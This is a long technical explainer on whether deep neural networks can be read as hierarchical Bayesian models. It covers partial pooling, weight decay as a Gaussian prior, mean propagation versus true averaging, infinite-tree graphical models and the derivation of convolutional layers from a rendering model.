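# Deep neural networks as hierarchical Bayesian models: what the claim says, where it is exactly true, and what it explains

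## Bayes' rule, hierarchical models and multilayer networks

A deep neural network is a function that passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. A hierarchical Bayesian model is a probability model with several levels of unknown quantities, in which the distribution of one unknown depends on another unknown that has its own distribution. Statisticians have used such models since at least the early 1980s, for example to compare schools or states.

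Hierarchical Bayesian models and deep neural networks are both chains of layers, and several authors have argued that the resemblance extends beyond their diagrams. Polson and Sokolov (2017), in *Deep Learning*, describe the field as using hierarchical layers of latent variables, which are unobserved random quantities in the model. *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning* (2019) goes further and interprets the whole architecture of a deep network as a Bayesian model, in which some hidden layers form a prior and the rest form a likelihood. Is a deep network a hierarchical Bayesian model, and what would follow if it were?

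If deep neural networks are hierarchical Bayesian models, they could share the practical benefits of Bayesian methods. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) lists three: probabilities that better match observed error rates, a way to separate uncertainty from lack of knowledge and noise in the data, and explicit assumptions. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, also expects more accurate predictions. But if the claim holds only for specially constructed networks, ordinary networks don't automatically get these benefits. Much depends on which quantities we treat as random, so we need some definitions.

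### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule relates a hypothesis H, which may be the value of some unknown quantity, to data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

The prior, P(H), is the belief about the unknown before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(D|H), is the probability of the data given the unknown. The posterior, P(H|D), is the belief after seeing the data. The denominator, called the marginal likelihood or evidence, is the probability the model assigns to the data, averaged over its prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one, and statisticians also use it to compare how well two models account for the same data.

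Usually one wants a prediction more than a belief about H. Write w for the unknown parameters of a model, x for a new input and y for its outcome. The posterior predictive distribution averages over every value of the parameters, weighted by posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Bob Carpenter's *Generalized linear neural network models* describes how to simulate the posterior predictive distribution by repeatedly drawing a set of parameters from the posterior, then drawing an outcome using those parameters. The simulated outcomes vary partly because the parameters are uncertain (epistemic uncertainty), which more data would reduce, and partly because the outcomes themselves are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty), which more data would not reduce.

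### Hierarchical models and partial pooling

A model becomes hierarchical when its prior splits into a sequence of conditional distributions. The blog post *A Statistical View of Deep Learning (VI)* (2015) gives the general form for unknowns z1 to zL:

p(z) = p(z1|z2) p(z2|z3) … p(zL−1|zL) p(zL)

It is easiest to read from right to left. First, zL is drawn from its own distribution. Its value then sets the distribution of the unknown below it, and so on down to z1, which is closest to the data.

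The smallest useful case has groups and a population. Suppose that a coaching programme raised test scores by 10 points in one school, while the mean effect across schools is 4. The measurement in the school has noise with variance σ², and the true effects differ between schools with variance τ². What is the best estimate for this school? Taking the measurement at face value gives 10 and ignores the other schools. Treating all schools as identical gives 4 and ignores this one. The posterior mean under normal distributions lies between them:

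estimate = 4 + [τ²/(τ²+σ²)] (10−4)

With equal variances, the fraction is one half and the estimate is 7. If the variance between schools is smaller than the measurement variance, say τ² = σ²/3, the fraction falls to a quarter and the estimate to 5.5. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The formula is a weighted average of 4 and 10, with each number weighted in proportion to one over its variance. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√(1/τ² + 1/σ²), which is about 0.71σ in the first case and 0.5σ in the second.

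So far we have taken the 4 and the τ² as given. In a hierarchical Bayesian model they are also unknown and have their own priors, so the levels interact. A result from one school shifts the estimate of the population mean, which shifts the estimates for all the other schools.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, illustrate the effect with Rubin's 1981 analysis of coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test, in eight New Jersey high schools. The hierarchical model lowers the largest raw effect, 28 points with a standard error of 15, to 11, and raises another school's from −3 to 6. To test whether such strong pooling helps, they simulated the eight schools 1,000 times with known true effects. With separate estimates, 7% of the comparisons between schools were statistically significant, and only 63% of those had the correct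 sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the correct sign.

The same weight appears in current machine learning. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies it to reward models, which predict the scores people give to an AI system's answers. Some raters bunch their scores together and others use the whole 0–100 scale, so Raj fits a separate line for each of 1,394 raters and then pulls each line towards the population average using the weight τ²/(τ²+V), where V is the sampling variance of that rater's fit. Typical prediction error fell from 25.52 points with one line for everybody to 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with partial pooling. Most of the gain came from letting raters differ, though pooling beat the separate fits for 77% of raters. Strictly speaking, the method is empirical Bayes, because it uses a single estimate of τ² instead of giving τ² a distribution.

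### What a multilayer network computes

In the simplest architecture, the feedforward network, information moves in one direction only. Call the input x and the outputs of the successive layers h1, h2 and so on:

h1 = s(W1 x + b1)
h2 = s(W2 h1 + b2)
…
y = WL hL−1 + bL

Each W is a matrix of weights, and each b is a vector of offsets, or biases. The activation function s acts on each number separately. A common choice, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, the whole network would reduce to a single linear function.

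Suppose a network has two hidden units and receives the input 2. The first unit computes 1.5×2 − 1 = 2 and outputs 2. The second computes −1×2 + 1 = −1 and outputs 0, because negative values are replaced with 0. The output layer multiplies these outputs by 1.5 and 4 and adds 0.5, so the network returns 3.5. The same input gives the same hidden values every time, which is how most people train and use networks. We call such a network a deterministic network.

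In *It's all neural nets to me*, Carpenter (2025) treats a neural network as a drop-in replacement for the linear part of a regression model, with the rest of the model supplying the probabilities. Ordinary regression assumes that outcomes scatter around a straight-line prediction, and they can scatter around a network's output instead. For yes-or-no outcomes, a function converts the network's output into a probability. For a choice among several classes, the softmax function turns a list of outputs into probabilities that add up to one.

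### Training losses as probabilities

Seen this way, the usual training objectives are likelihoods under another name. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, go through the steps. Assume that the target t follows a normal distribution with variance σ² around the network's output y. The negative logarithm of its probability is then

−log p(t|x,w) = (t−y)²/(2σ²) + constant

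The constant does not depend on the weights, so the weights that make the data most probable are exactly those with the smallest squared error. In the example above, a target of 3 would give a squared error of 0.25. The probabilities of independent training examples multiply, so their logarithms add, which is why training sums the loss over the dataset.

In classification, the cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

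Now give every weight a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Adding the logarithm of this prior to the logarithm of the likelihood, and dropping constants, turns the search for the most probable weights into the problem of minimising

Σ(t−y)² + (σ²/τ²) Σw²

The extra term is an L2 penalty, which raises the loss for large weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers a loss by repeated small steps down its slope. With the penalty included, each step of size η multiplies every weight by (1 − 2ησ²/τ²) before making the usual correction. For a step size of 0.1, a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 100, the multiplier is 0.998, so the penalty shrinks each weight by 0.2% per step. Network researchers independently developed the same rule and called it weight decay.

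The partial-pooling example has the same form, with a single unknown θ in place of the network and a penalty that pulls it towards 4 instead of zero. The expression to minimise is (10−θ)² + (σ²/τ²)(θ−4)², which is smallest at θ = 7 when the variances are equal and at θ = 5.5 when τ² = σ²/3. Penalised training and hierarchical shrinkage are the same calculation here, but the minimisation does not give the width of the posterior.

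### Why the most probable weights are not enough

The maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate is the most probable value of the unknowns under the posterior. Polson and Sokolov describe deep predictors as regularised MAP estimators. Ordinary training can therefore be described in Bayesian terms, but Wilson calls MAP training "not at all Bayesian" because it picks one setting of the weights instead of averaging over all of them. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as the difference between learning by optimisation and learning by integration.

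Suppose, for example, that only two settings of the weights are compatible with the data, with posterior probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The first gives a 90% chance of a tumour in a new image, and the second gives a 30% chance. The MAP estimate is the first setting, so its prediction is 90%. The posterior predictive probability is the weighted average of the two, 0.55×0.9 + 0.45×0.3, or 63%.

Wilson accepts that averaging is nearly pointless when the posterior is sharply peaked, because the data then leave only one serious candidate. He argues that for neural networks the data typically leave a great many good settings of the weights, which make different predictions on new inputs. Ordinary training can still count as a very crude approximation to Bayesian inference that replaces the entire posterior with a single point. Averaging properly over a network's weights is much harder, mostly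 because it takes so much computation.

Even the MAP reading needs some care. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proves that weight decay and an L2 penalty coincide for plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. They differ for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. Adam also rescales the gradient of the penalty, so the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less. AdamW avoids this by applying the decay as a separate step, and has become the standard optimiser for large networks. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that momentum alone, which carries part of each step over into the next, is enough to break the equivalence.

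According to theoretical results collected in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), if AdamW converges, it converges to a solution under a cap on the size of the largest weight. For the newer optimiser Muon, the cap is on how far a weight matrix can stretch a vector. One could translate either cap into a prior, but it would be flat up to the limit and zero beyond it, unlike the Gaussian prior in the textbook derivation. This affects the largest systems, since *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that frontier training is now shifting from AdamW to Muon.

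A more basic objection is that a Gaussian prior cannot explain why weight decay works. *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020) argues this from experiments in which weight decay became unnecessary when training ran for long enough, since prior knowledge should not depend on training time. A partial reply is that stopping training early is itself equivalent, in special cases, to a Gaussian prior whose variance grows with the number of steps, as Griffiths and colleagues point out. But a prior that widens as training continues describes the behaviour of an algorithm, and is hard to see as a belief about the weights held before seeing the data.

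### Three places for the randomness

If the loss function alone does not make a network Bayesian, something inside or around the network has to be random. Three things could be random, and each gives a different version of the claim.

**Activations.** In this version, the hidden layers are latent variables, and the values an ordinary network computes are the means of their distributions. The 2015 blog post makes the case for networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probabilities of hidden yes-or-no variables, with the qualification that each layer influences the next only through its mean. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to every layer of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and obtains a hierarchical latent-variable model with one level per layer. Without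 the noise, each distribution would shrink to a point and Bayes' rule would have nothing to update.

**Weights.** In this version of the claim, training is inference about the weights, which have a prior and a posterior distribution instead of single values. Jospin and colleagues call such a model a Bayesian neural network. With a fixed Gaussian prior, the weights are the only level of unknowns. The model is hierarchical in the sense of the schools example only if something above the weights, such as the prior variance, is also unknown.

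**Tasks.** In this version of the claim, a network trained on many related tasks learns the prior that those tasks share, just as the model in the coaching study estimated a population mean from eight schools. Each task has its own weights, drawn from a common distribution, and data from one task improve the starting point for the others. This version is the closest match to partial pooling and does not require random hidden units.

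### Inference by a network and inference about a network

Griffiths and colleagues distinguish two ways of connecting networks with Bayes' rule that are easy to confuse. A network can carry out Bayesian inference about something in the world, or a statistician can do so about the network's weights.

A network with no hidden layers can do exact Bayesian inference. Suppose that half of all e-mail is spam, and that a certain word appears in 80% of spam and 20% of other messages. By Bayes' rule, a message has an 80% chance of being spam if it contains the word and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A single sigmoid unit computes 1/(1+exp(−b−wx)), where x is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise. If the bias b is log(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, and the weight w is log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8), about 2.77, the unit returns exactly these two probabilities. The match remains exact with more words, each with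 its own weight, provided the words occur independently within each class.

The weight of 2.77 is a fixed number with no prior or posterior. The unit is a deterministic network that performs exact Bayesian inference about e-mail, but the example involves no Bayesian inference about the unit itself. Conversely, a statistician can compute a posterior over the weights of a network that predicts house prices, even though no layer of that network computes a posterior over anything.

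## Reading the forward pass as a chain of conditional averages

The spam unit matched Bayes' rule exactly, but the match fails when we stack units into layers, because a hidden unit passes on a probability where the derivation requires a definite yes or no. How much of the hierarchical reading applies to an ordinary network depends on how large the mismatch is and on whether another probability model can make the match exact again.

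### A logistic unit as a posterior

Take two classes, y = 1 and y = 0, and features x1 to xd that each equal 1 or 0. Assume that the features are independent within each class, so that once you know the class, one feature tells you nothing about another. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class 1 (its probability divided by that of class 0) equal the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio per feature. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

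log [P(y=1|x)/P(y=0|x)] = log [P(y=1)/P(y=0)] + Σj log [P(xj|y=1)/P(xj|y=0)]

The function sigmoid(a) = 1/(1+exp(−a)) converts log odds back into a probability. The posterior is therefore a sigmoid of a sum, and so is the output of a network unit. One mismatch remains. In the Bayesian sum, a feature contributes one number when it is present and another when it is absent, while an input to a unit contributes either its weight or nothing. Griffiths and colleagues deal with this by moving the contributions of absent features into the bias. Write rj for the probability that feature j is present in class 1, and qj for the same probability in class 0. The weights and the bias are then

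wj = log (rj/qj) − log [(1−rj)/(1−qj)]
b = log [P(y=1)/P(y=0)] + Σj log [(1−rj)/(1−qj)]

Suppose the spam filter also looks for a second word, which appears in 10% of spam and 40% of other messages. The formulas give that word a weight of −1.79 and move the bias from −1.39 to −0.98. A message with only the first word has log odds of 1.79, or an 86% chance of being spam. With both words the log odds are zero, so the chance of spam is 50%. Multiplying the word frequencies gives the same answer, since 0.8×0.1 equals 0.2×0.4.

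The formulas can give the wrong answer when the independence assumption fails. If the second word had the same frequencies as the first and always appeared alongside it, the formulas would count the same evidence twice and return 94% instead of the correct 80%. A unit trained directly on labelled messages would avoid this error, because training picks the weights that best predict the label. Griffiths and colleagues describe this as the difference between a generative model, which specifies how each class produces its features, and a discriminative model, which only maps features to classes.

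The discriminative unit handles missing data less well than the generative model. Suppose the second word is illegible. The generative model drops that word from the sum and returns 80%. Setting the unit's corresponding input to 0 gives 86%, because an input of 0 means the word is absent.

### Stacked regressions

Statisticians know the logistic unit as logistic regression, one member of a family called generalised linear models. Every member takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a function that returns the mean of the outcome. Shakir Mohamed's blog post *A Statistical View of Deep Learning (I)* describes a deep feedforward network as a generalised linear model applied recursively, with the output of one serving as the input of the next:

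E[y|x] = fL(WL … f2(W2 f1(W1 x)))

Many activation functions have a counterpart in statistics. The sigmoid is used in logistic regression and the softmax in multinomial regression. The rectified linear unit corresponds to the tobit model, which handles quantities that cannot fall below zero, but the match is inexact because noise in a tobit model enters before the cut-off at zero. When the weighted sum is 0 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the tobit model's mean outcome is 0.40, while a rectified linear unit returns 0.

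Polson and Sokolov similarly describe the conditional mean of the outcome as a "stacked generalized linear model" and place the probability model on the output. This statistical description is exact for any depth and activation function, but it is limited because only y is random. The hidden layers are intermediate results in calculating that mean, and the network is a regression on functions of x learned in training. The network has no counterpart to the unknown school effects or the unknown population mean in the coaching study.

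*A Statistical View of Deep Learning (VI)*, a later post in Mohamed's series, makes the hidden layers random as well. For sigmoid units, whose hidden variables are yes-or-no, the model is

P(h1=1|x) = sigmoid(W1 x)
P(h2=1|h1) = sigmoid(W2 h1)
…
P(y=1|hL) = sigmoid(WL+1 hL)

This is a proper hierarchical model, conditional on x. It has the same form as a sigmoid belief network, which researchers have also trained in its own right. Mohamed calls such models "hierarchical models of means", because a layer influences the next one only by setting its mean. Statisticians also build hierarchies in which one level sets the variance of another, and Mohamed notes that deep learning rarely uses them.

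He then writes the output of the network as a sequence of nested expectations, one per layer. Nested expectations are the right way to compute the mean of y in this model. But an ordinary forward pass doesn't compute them. With one hidden layer, the two calculations are

model: E[y|x] = E[ sigmoid(W2 h1) | x ]
network: sigmoid( W2 E[h1|x] )

The model averages the outputs over the random values of the hidden layer, whereas the network averages the hidden layer first and applies the sigmoid to that average. The two results are equal if the activation function is linear or if h1 is not random, but otherwise they generally differ.

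### Averaging outputs and propagating means

The spam filter shows a small version of the gap. Suppose a message is badly scanned, so there is only a 75% chance that the first word is present. The spam probability is 80% with the word and 20% without it, so the correct answer is 0.75×0.8 + 0.25×0.2, or 65%. If we feed 0.75 into the original one-word unit, it returns 67%.

Larger weights make the gap wider. Suppose a hidden variable h equals 1 with probability 0.5 and feeds an output unit with weight 4 and no bias. The output is sigmoid(4) = 0.982 when h is 1 and sigmoid(0) = 0.5 when h is 0, so the average is 0.741. A network with the same weights instead uses the mean of h and computes sigmoid(4×0.5) = 0.881.

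The value 0.881 is also an average, but a geometric one. The geometric mean of the two probabilities for y = 1 is √(0.982×0.5), or 0.701, and for y = 0 it is √(0.018×0.5), or 0.095. Rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.881 and 0.119. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) gives this result for dropout, a training method that switches off random units and compensates at test time by scaling down the weights. Halving the weights reproduces the rescaled geometric mean exactly for a single sigmoid or softmax layer, and approximately for networks with nonlinear hidden layers. The forward pass through one layer therefore averages log odds, whereas the rules of probability require averaging the probabilities themselves.

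The gap depends mainly on the variance of the weighted sum that enters the unit. If the hidden variables are independent, this variance is

v = Σ wi² pi (1−pi)

where pi is the probability that hidden variable i equals 1. In the example, v is 16×0.25, or 4. The variance is small when the hidden probabilities are close to 0 or 1, or when the weights are small. Making the layer wider doesn't help by itself, because standard starting weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, so their squares add up to about the same total at any width.

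Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018), in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, give an example with more serious consequences. A sigmoid unit acts as an AND gate, outputting 0.95 when both inputs are 1 and 0.05 or less otherwise. If each input independently has a 50% chance of being 1, both are 1 in 25% of cases, and the average output is 0.26. The network instead replaces each input with its mean, 0.5, and returns 0.05. It returns the same 0.05 when one input is certainly 1 and the other certainly 0.

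The example is aimed at a popular explanation of networks, in which hidden units give the probability that an image contains a wheel or a roof, and later units combine these into the probability of a car. Shekhovtsov and colleagues call this reading conceptually flawed, since the next layer does not use the numbers as probabilities. Training can still make the final output accurate, but the hidden values may then have no interpretation as probabilities.

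They also measured the gap in image classifiers with random yes-or-no hidden units, by comparing an ordinary forward pass with the average of 1,000 random runs. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the hidden means were off by at most 0.2 standard deviations, but the class probabilities had a KL divergence of 6.0. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions, and 6.0 means that the probabilities typically differ by a factor of about 400. A deeper network for small photographs had a divergence of 3.46. The ordinary pass was much more accurate when the randomness came from 20% dropout instead, with divergences of 0.02 and 0.05.

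Their remedy is to pass a variance forward along with each mean. For a sigmoid unit, the simplest version divides the weighted sum by √(1 + 3v/π²) before applying the sigmoid. In the example with weight 4, this gives 0.793 and removes more than half of the error. In the two image classifiers, it cut the divergence from 6.0 to 0.06 and from 3.46 to 0.21. The method still treats the units in a layer as independent, and its errors built up with depth when the uncertainty came from noisy input images.

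Exact averaging is infeasible in networks of this size. Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan point out in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks* that it requires a sum over every configuration of the hidden units, and 100 yes-or-no units already have about 10^30 configurations. A forward pass approximates the average with much less computation, but its measured quality varies a great deal from one network to another.

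### An infinite tree that matches the network exactly

One can also leave the network unchanged and look for a different model that it fits exactly. Suppose we replace the hidden variable of weight 4 with two independent copies of weight 2, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5. The total input to the output unit is now 0 with probability ¼, 2 with probability ½ and 4 with probability ¼. Averaging the output over these probabilities gives 0.811, which is closer to the network's 0.881.

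Adding more copies brings the average output still closer to sigmoid(2), the value that the network computes. With L copies, the total input is 4 times the fraction of copies that equal 1, and its variance is 4/L. As L grows, the fraction converges to 0.5 by the law of large numbers, so in the limit the total input is always 2 and the average output is sigmoid(2).

Li, Thomson and colleagues (2024), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, extend this idea to networks of any depth. A probabilistic graphical model represents random variables as points and direct dependences as lines between them. When the lines form a tree, with only one path between any two points, exact inference is easy. The construction has two steps:

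1. Unroll the network into a tree. If a hidden unit feeds three units in the next layer, give each of the three its own copy of the unit, along with copies of everything that feeds it.
2. Replace every parent in the tree with L copies, again including everything above them, and divide the corresponding weights by L.

Li and colleagues prove that as L grows without limit, the probability that any hidden or output variable equals 1, given the input, becomes exactly the activation of the corresponding unit in the sigmoid network. The proof goes layer by layer. If the probabilities in one layer equal the activations, the sum over the copies of that layer's variables converges to the weighted sum that the network computes, so the probabilities in the next layer equal the activations too.

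The proof uses an undirected graph, which attaches a weight to each pair of connected variables without specifying which one depends on the other. For a finite number of copies, its numbers differ from those of the directed model we have used so far. The table shows both sets of numbers for the example with a total weight of 4.

| Copies of h | Weight of each copy | P(y=1), directed | P(y=1), undirected | P(a given copy is 1) after observing y=1, directed |
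|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.741 | 0.965 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.811 | 0.946 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.844 | 0.923 | 0.534 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.879 | 0.883 | 0.501 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.500 |

As the number of copies of h grows, the directed values approach 0.881 from below and the undirected values from above. The connection in the undirected graph favours states in which h and y are both 1, so it raises the probability that h is 1 even when y is unobserved. With a single copy, that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.965. When the weight is divided among many copies, y has a negligible effect on each one.

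The table shows that the directed and undirected versions of such a tree are different distributions when the number of copies is finite, although an appendix to the paper treats them as the same. They differ for a reason Saul and colleagues had identified in their work on sigmoid belief networks: the directed model contains an extra term, log(1+exp(weighted sum)), which a graph built from the pairwise weights alone leaves out. The main result still holds because the difference disappears as the number of copies goes to infinity.

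Gradient descent on a sigmoid network is also gradient descent on the likelihood of the infinite tree. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, works back from the output and multiplies by a weight and the slope of the sigmoid at each layer. In the tree, the corresponding factor is the change in one variable's probability when its neighbour nearer the output switches from 0 to 1. That change is sigmoid(a+w/L) − sigmoid(a), where a is the variable's total input and w is the original weight. Summed over L copies, it converges to w times the slope as L grows.

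### What the matching model looks like

This theorem holds for ordinary sigmoid networks without any change to the network. But an exact match alone is easy to obtain. Shekhovtsov and colleagues note that any deterministic network is already a special case of a layered probability model, in which each layer puts all of its probability on a single value. The infinite tree is more interesting than this special case only if its hidden variables do something that fixed values would not.

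The last column of the table shows that observing the outcome tells us less about each copy of h as the number of copies grows. With one copy, observing y = 1 raises the probability that h = 1 from 0.5 to 0.663, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. With 100 copies, the probability for each copy rises only to 0.501, and in the limit it does not change at all. Each copy is still random, but the next layer depends only on the average of the copies, which is fixed when there are infinitely many. Partial pooling relies on outcomes carrying information about the level above them, so it does not work in the infinite tree.

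The tree is also very different from the network it matches. A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output has 13 units. Unrolling it gives a tree of 85 variables, or 65,641 with ten copies of every parent. All of these variables share the network's few dozen weights. Unrolling also discards the dependence between units that share a parent, since each now has its own copy of that parent. Li and colleagues accept that the tree is a substantial approximation to the direct model, whose diagram has the same shape as the network.

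The exact result covers sigmoid units. Most modern networks use rectified linear units or similar functions, whose outputs have no upper limit and so can't be read directly as probabilities. For activation functions other than the sigmoid, Li and colleagues sketch an extension that normalises the activations so that they can serve as probabilities. They describe this as a further approximation and leave the details to later work.

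Li and colleagues also tried to use the tree in practice. They fine-tuned trained networks with L set to a finite number, so that hidden values varied randomly around the activations. On synthetic data generated with small weights, where they could calculate the true probabilities, L = 10 reduced the average error from 0.034 to 0.024 after long training. With the largest weights, the error rose from 0.055 to 0.073. On a dataset about forest cover, the predicted probabilities agreed better with the observed frequencies in three of four settings. In one case, fine-tuning took about 630 seconds, compared with 60 for the original training.

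With L = 1,000, the synthetic-data errors were almost the same as the plain network's, as the theorem predicts. The gains came from stopping at ten copies, where the hidden variables are still somewhat uncertain. These gains are evidence for using random hidden units, which an ordinary forward pass does not have.

The hierarchy of means also differs from the logistic unit at the start of this section in the direction of its arrows. In the logistic unit, the class produced the features, and Bayes' rule worked back from the features to the class. In the hierarchy, the arrows run from x through the hidden layers to y, so a hidden variable is a step towards the prediction, not a cause of the input. The forward pass approximates the probability of each hidden variable given x. It does not use y, which is reasonable because y is what the network predicts.

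Inferring hidden causes also requires information to flow from children to parents. Saul and colleagues derive an equation for the approximate mean of each hidden variable once some variables in the network have been observed. It contains the weighted sum of the parents' means, as in a forward pass, but also terms from the variable's children, so the equations have to be solved together by repeated updating. A single pass through an ordinary network includes only the weighted sum from the parents. Layers that infer causes have to be derived from a model of how those causes generate x.

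## Deriving network layers as inference in a generative model

The identity, position and lighting of an object determine the pixels of a photograph, and recognising the object means working back from the pixels to those causes. A researcher can model how the causes produce the data, use Bayes' rule to derive an algorithm that infers the causes from the data, and check whether its steps match the layers of a network. If they do, each operation in the network follows from an assumption about how the data arise.

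In 2003, Tai Sing Lee and David Mumford proposed that the visual cortex performs hierarchical Bayesian inference. Its areas form a sequence from V1, where neurons respond to small edges, up to the inferotemporal cortex, where they respond to whole objects. In this theory, V1 weighs each possible interpretation v1 of an image by P(image|v1) P(v1|v2). The first factor is the evidence from the eye, and the second is a prior that feedback connections carry down from V2, the next area up. Lee and Mumford pointed to recordings in which V1 neurons responded to illusory edges, which are absent from the image, and did so later than V2 neurons. An ordinary feedforward network has no such feedback, so any derivation of its layers as inference has to explain how the inference works without it.

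### One layer from one rendering step

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk derive convolutional networks, which were then the standard architecture for images. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Rectified linear units then set negative sums to zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

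The simplest version of their model renders a patch of an image I as

I = a μ(c,g) + noise

Here c is the class of the object, and g is a nuisance variable, a property such as position that changes the pixels without changing the class. Each combination of c and g has its own template μ, a noise-free picture of the patch. The switch a equals 1 if the model draws the template and 0 if it leaves the patch blank.

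Assume that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and that all classes and positions are equally probable. Then

log p(I,c,g,a) = a(w·I + b) + log p(a) + constant
w = μ/σ², b = −|μ|²/(2σ²)

where w·I is the weighted sum of the pixels. Patel and colleagues look for the single most probable combination of causes, starting with the switch. If it is on, the expression equals w·I + b + log p(a=1), and if it is off, the expression equals log p(a=0), ignoring the constant. The larger of the two is

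max(w·I + b + log[p(a=1)/p(a=0)], 0) + log p(a=0)

This is a rectified linear unit plus a constant. Inference also has to find the object's position. A shifted object has the same template in a different place, so calculating w·I for every position is a convolution, and taking the maximum over positions is max-pooling.

Suppose a row of four pixels has values 0, 1, 2 and 0, and a two-pixel template has values 1 and 2. The noise variance is 1, and the switch is on half the time, so its log ratio is zero. Then w equals the template, and b is −(1+4)/2, or −2.5. At the three possible positions, w·I + b is −0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The rectified linear unit turns these into 0, 2.5 and 0, and max-pooling keeps 2.5. Since e^2.5 is about 12, the pixels are about 12 times as likely under a template in the middle position as under a blank patch.

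Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a class is a sum over all the positions and switch settings that could have produced the image. The derivation replaces this sum with its largest term, which can change the answer. Suppose class A has a relative likelihood of 4 at each of three positions, while class B has 5 at one position and almost zero at the others. Summing gives A a total of 12 against 5 for B, or a 71% chance, but taking the maximum picks B. Summing exactly over the switch would also replace the rectified linear unit with the smooth curve log(1+exp(u)), where u is the unit's input.

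Patel and colleagues justify taking the maximum for images with little noise, where one combination of causes is far more probable than all the others. In the limit of no noise, the posterior shrinks to a single point and the match with an ordinary network becomes exact, as it does for the infinite tree in the previous section, where the uncertainty also disappears.

### Stacking the rendering steps

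Real images vary in too many ways for a single list of templates. With ten classes and five nuisance variables of eight values each, the simple model would need 327,680 of them. The deep rendering mixture model builds its templates in stages instead. It draws a class, which supplies an abstract template zL. At each level below, it draws a nuisance value, which decides where the next piece of the template goes and whether it appears at all. Each nuisance value selects a matrix Λ, and

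z(l−1) = Λ(l) z(l), for l = L, …, 1
I = z0 + noise

A model with five levels and eight options per level needs only 40 matrices. Each template depends on the one above it and on a random choice, so the templates form a chain of conditional distributions, as a hierarchical model requires.

The classifier looks for the class and nuisance values that make z0·I as large as possible. Trying every combination would take far too long, but z0 is a product of matrices, and the search can go one level at a time. If a is not negative, then max(ab, ac) = a max(b, c), so the best choice at the lowest level is the same whatever happens above it. Working upwards from the image I(0) gives, at each level,

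I(l+1) = MaxPool(ReLU(Conv(I(l))))

which is a layer of a convolutional network. The procedure is a form of belief propagation, which computes probabilities in a graph by passing messages between neighbouring variables, here with maxima in place of sums.

The arithmetic fails when a is negative. With b = 2, c = 5 and a = −3, the largest product is −6, but multiplying a by the larger of b and c gives −15. Patel and colleagues therefore require all the intermediate templates to be non-negative. Without this requirement, each unit in the derived network would depend on the sign of the template above it, so information would also have to flow downwards. In the non-negative model, one upward pass is enough to find the class, which explains how a feedforward network could do without the feedback in Lee and Mumford's theory.

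The derivation also assumes that the noise has the same variance in every pixel and that all rendered templates have the same length. The second assumption allows the deep derivation to drop the term |μ|²/(2σ²), but it can't be exactly true, because turning every switch off produces a template of length zero.

The largest concession is to let the weights and biases vary freely. In the one-layer model, w and b both come from the template, so b = −σ²|w|²/2 before the switch adds its constant, and a filter with large weights must have a strongly negative bias. Ordinary training doesn't impose this constraint, so Patel and colleagues drop it. They call this a discriminative relaxation because it turns a generative model into a discriminative one. The forward pass still has the form of the inference algorithm, but its weights need not correspond to any template or noise level.

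### What the rendering model achieved

Patel and colleagues also trained the generative model itself, mostly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. It did about as well as a convolutional network of the same size when every label was available. With one layer, its test error was 1.21% against the network's 1.30%, and with five layers it was 0.89% against 0.81%. The one-layer model learned faster, reaching an error of 1.5% after 18 passes through the data, while the convolutional network took 40.

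The differences were much larger when labels were scarce. With only 100 of the digits labelled, the five-layer model had an error of 3.50%, against 22.98% for an ordinary convolutional network. Adding a penalty that keeps the predicted class frequencies close to the true ones cut the error to 0.57%, lower than all the rival methods in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a nine-layer model with 4,000 labels did worse than the best rival, with an error of 23.24% against 18.63%.

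The gains with few labels come from modelling the images, because such a model can learn from unlabelled images. A network trained only on labelled examples doesn't get this benefit just because its forward pass resembles inference.

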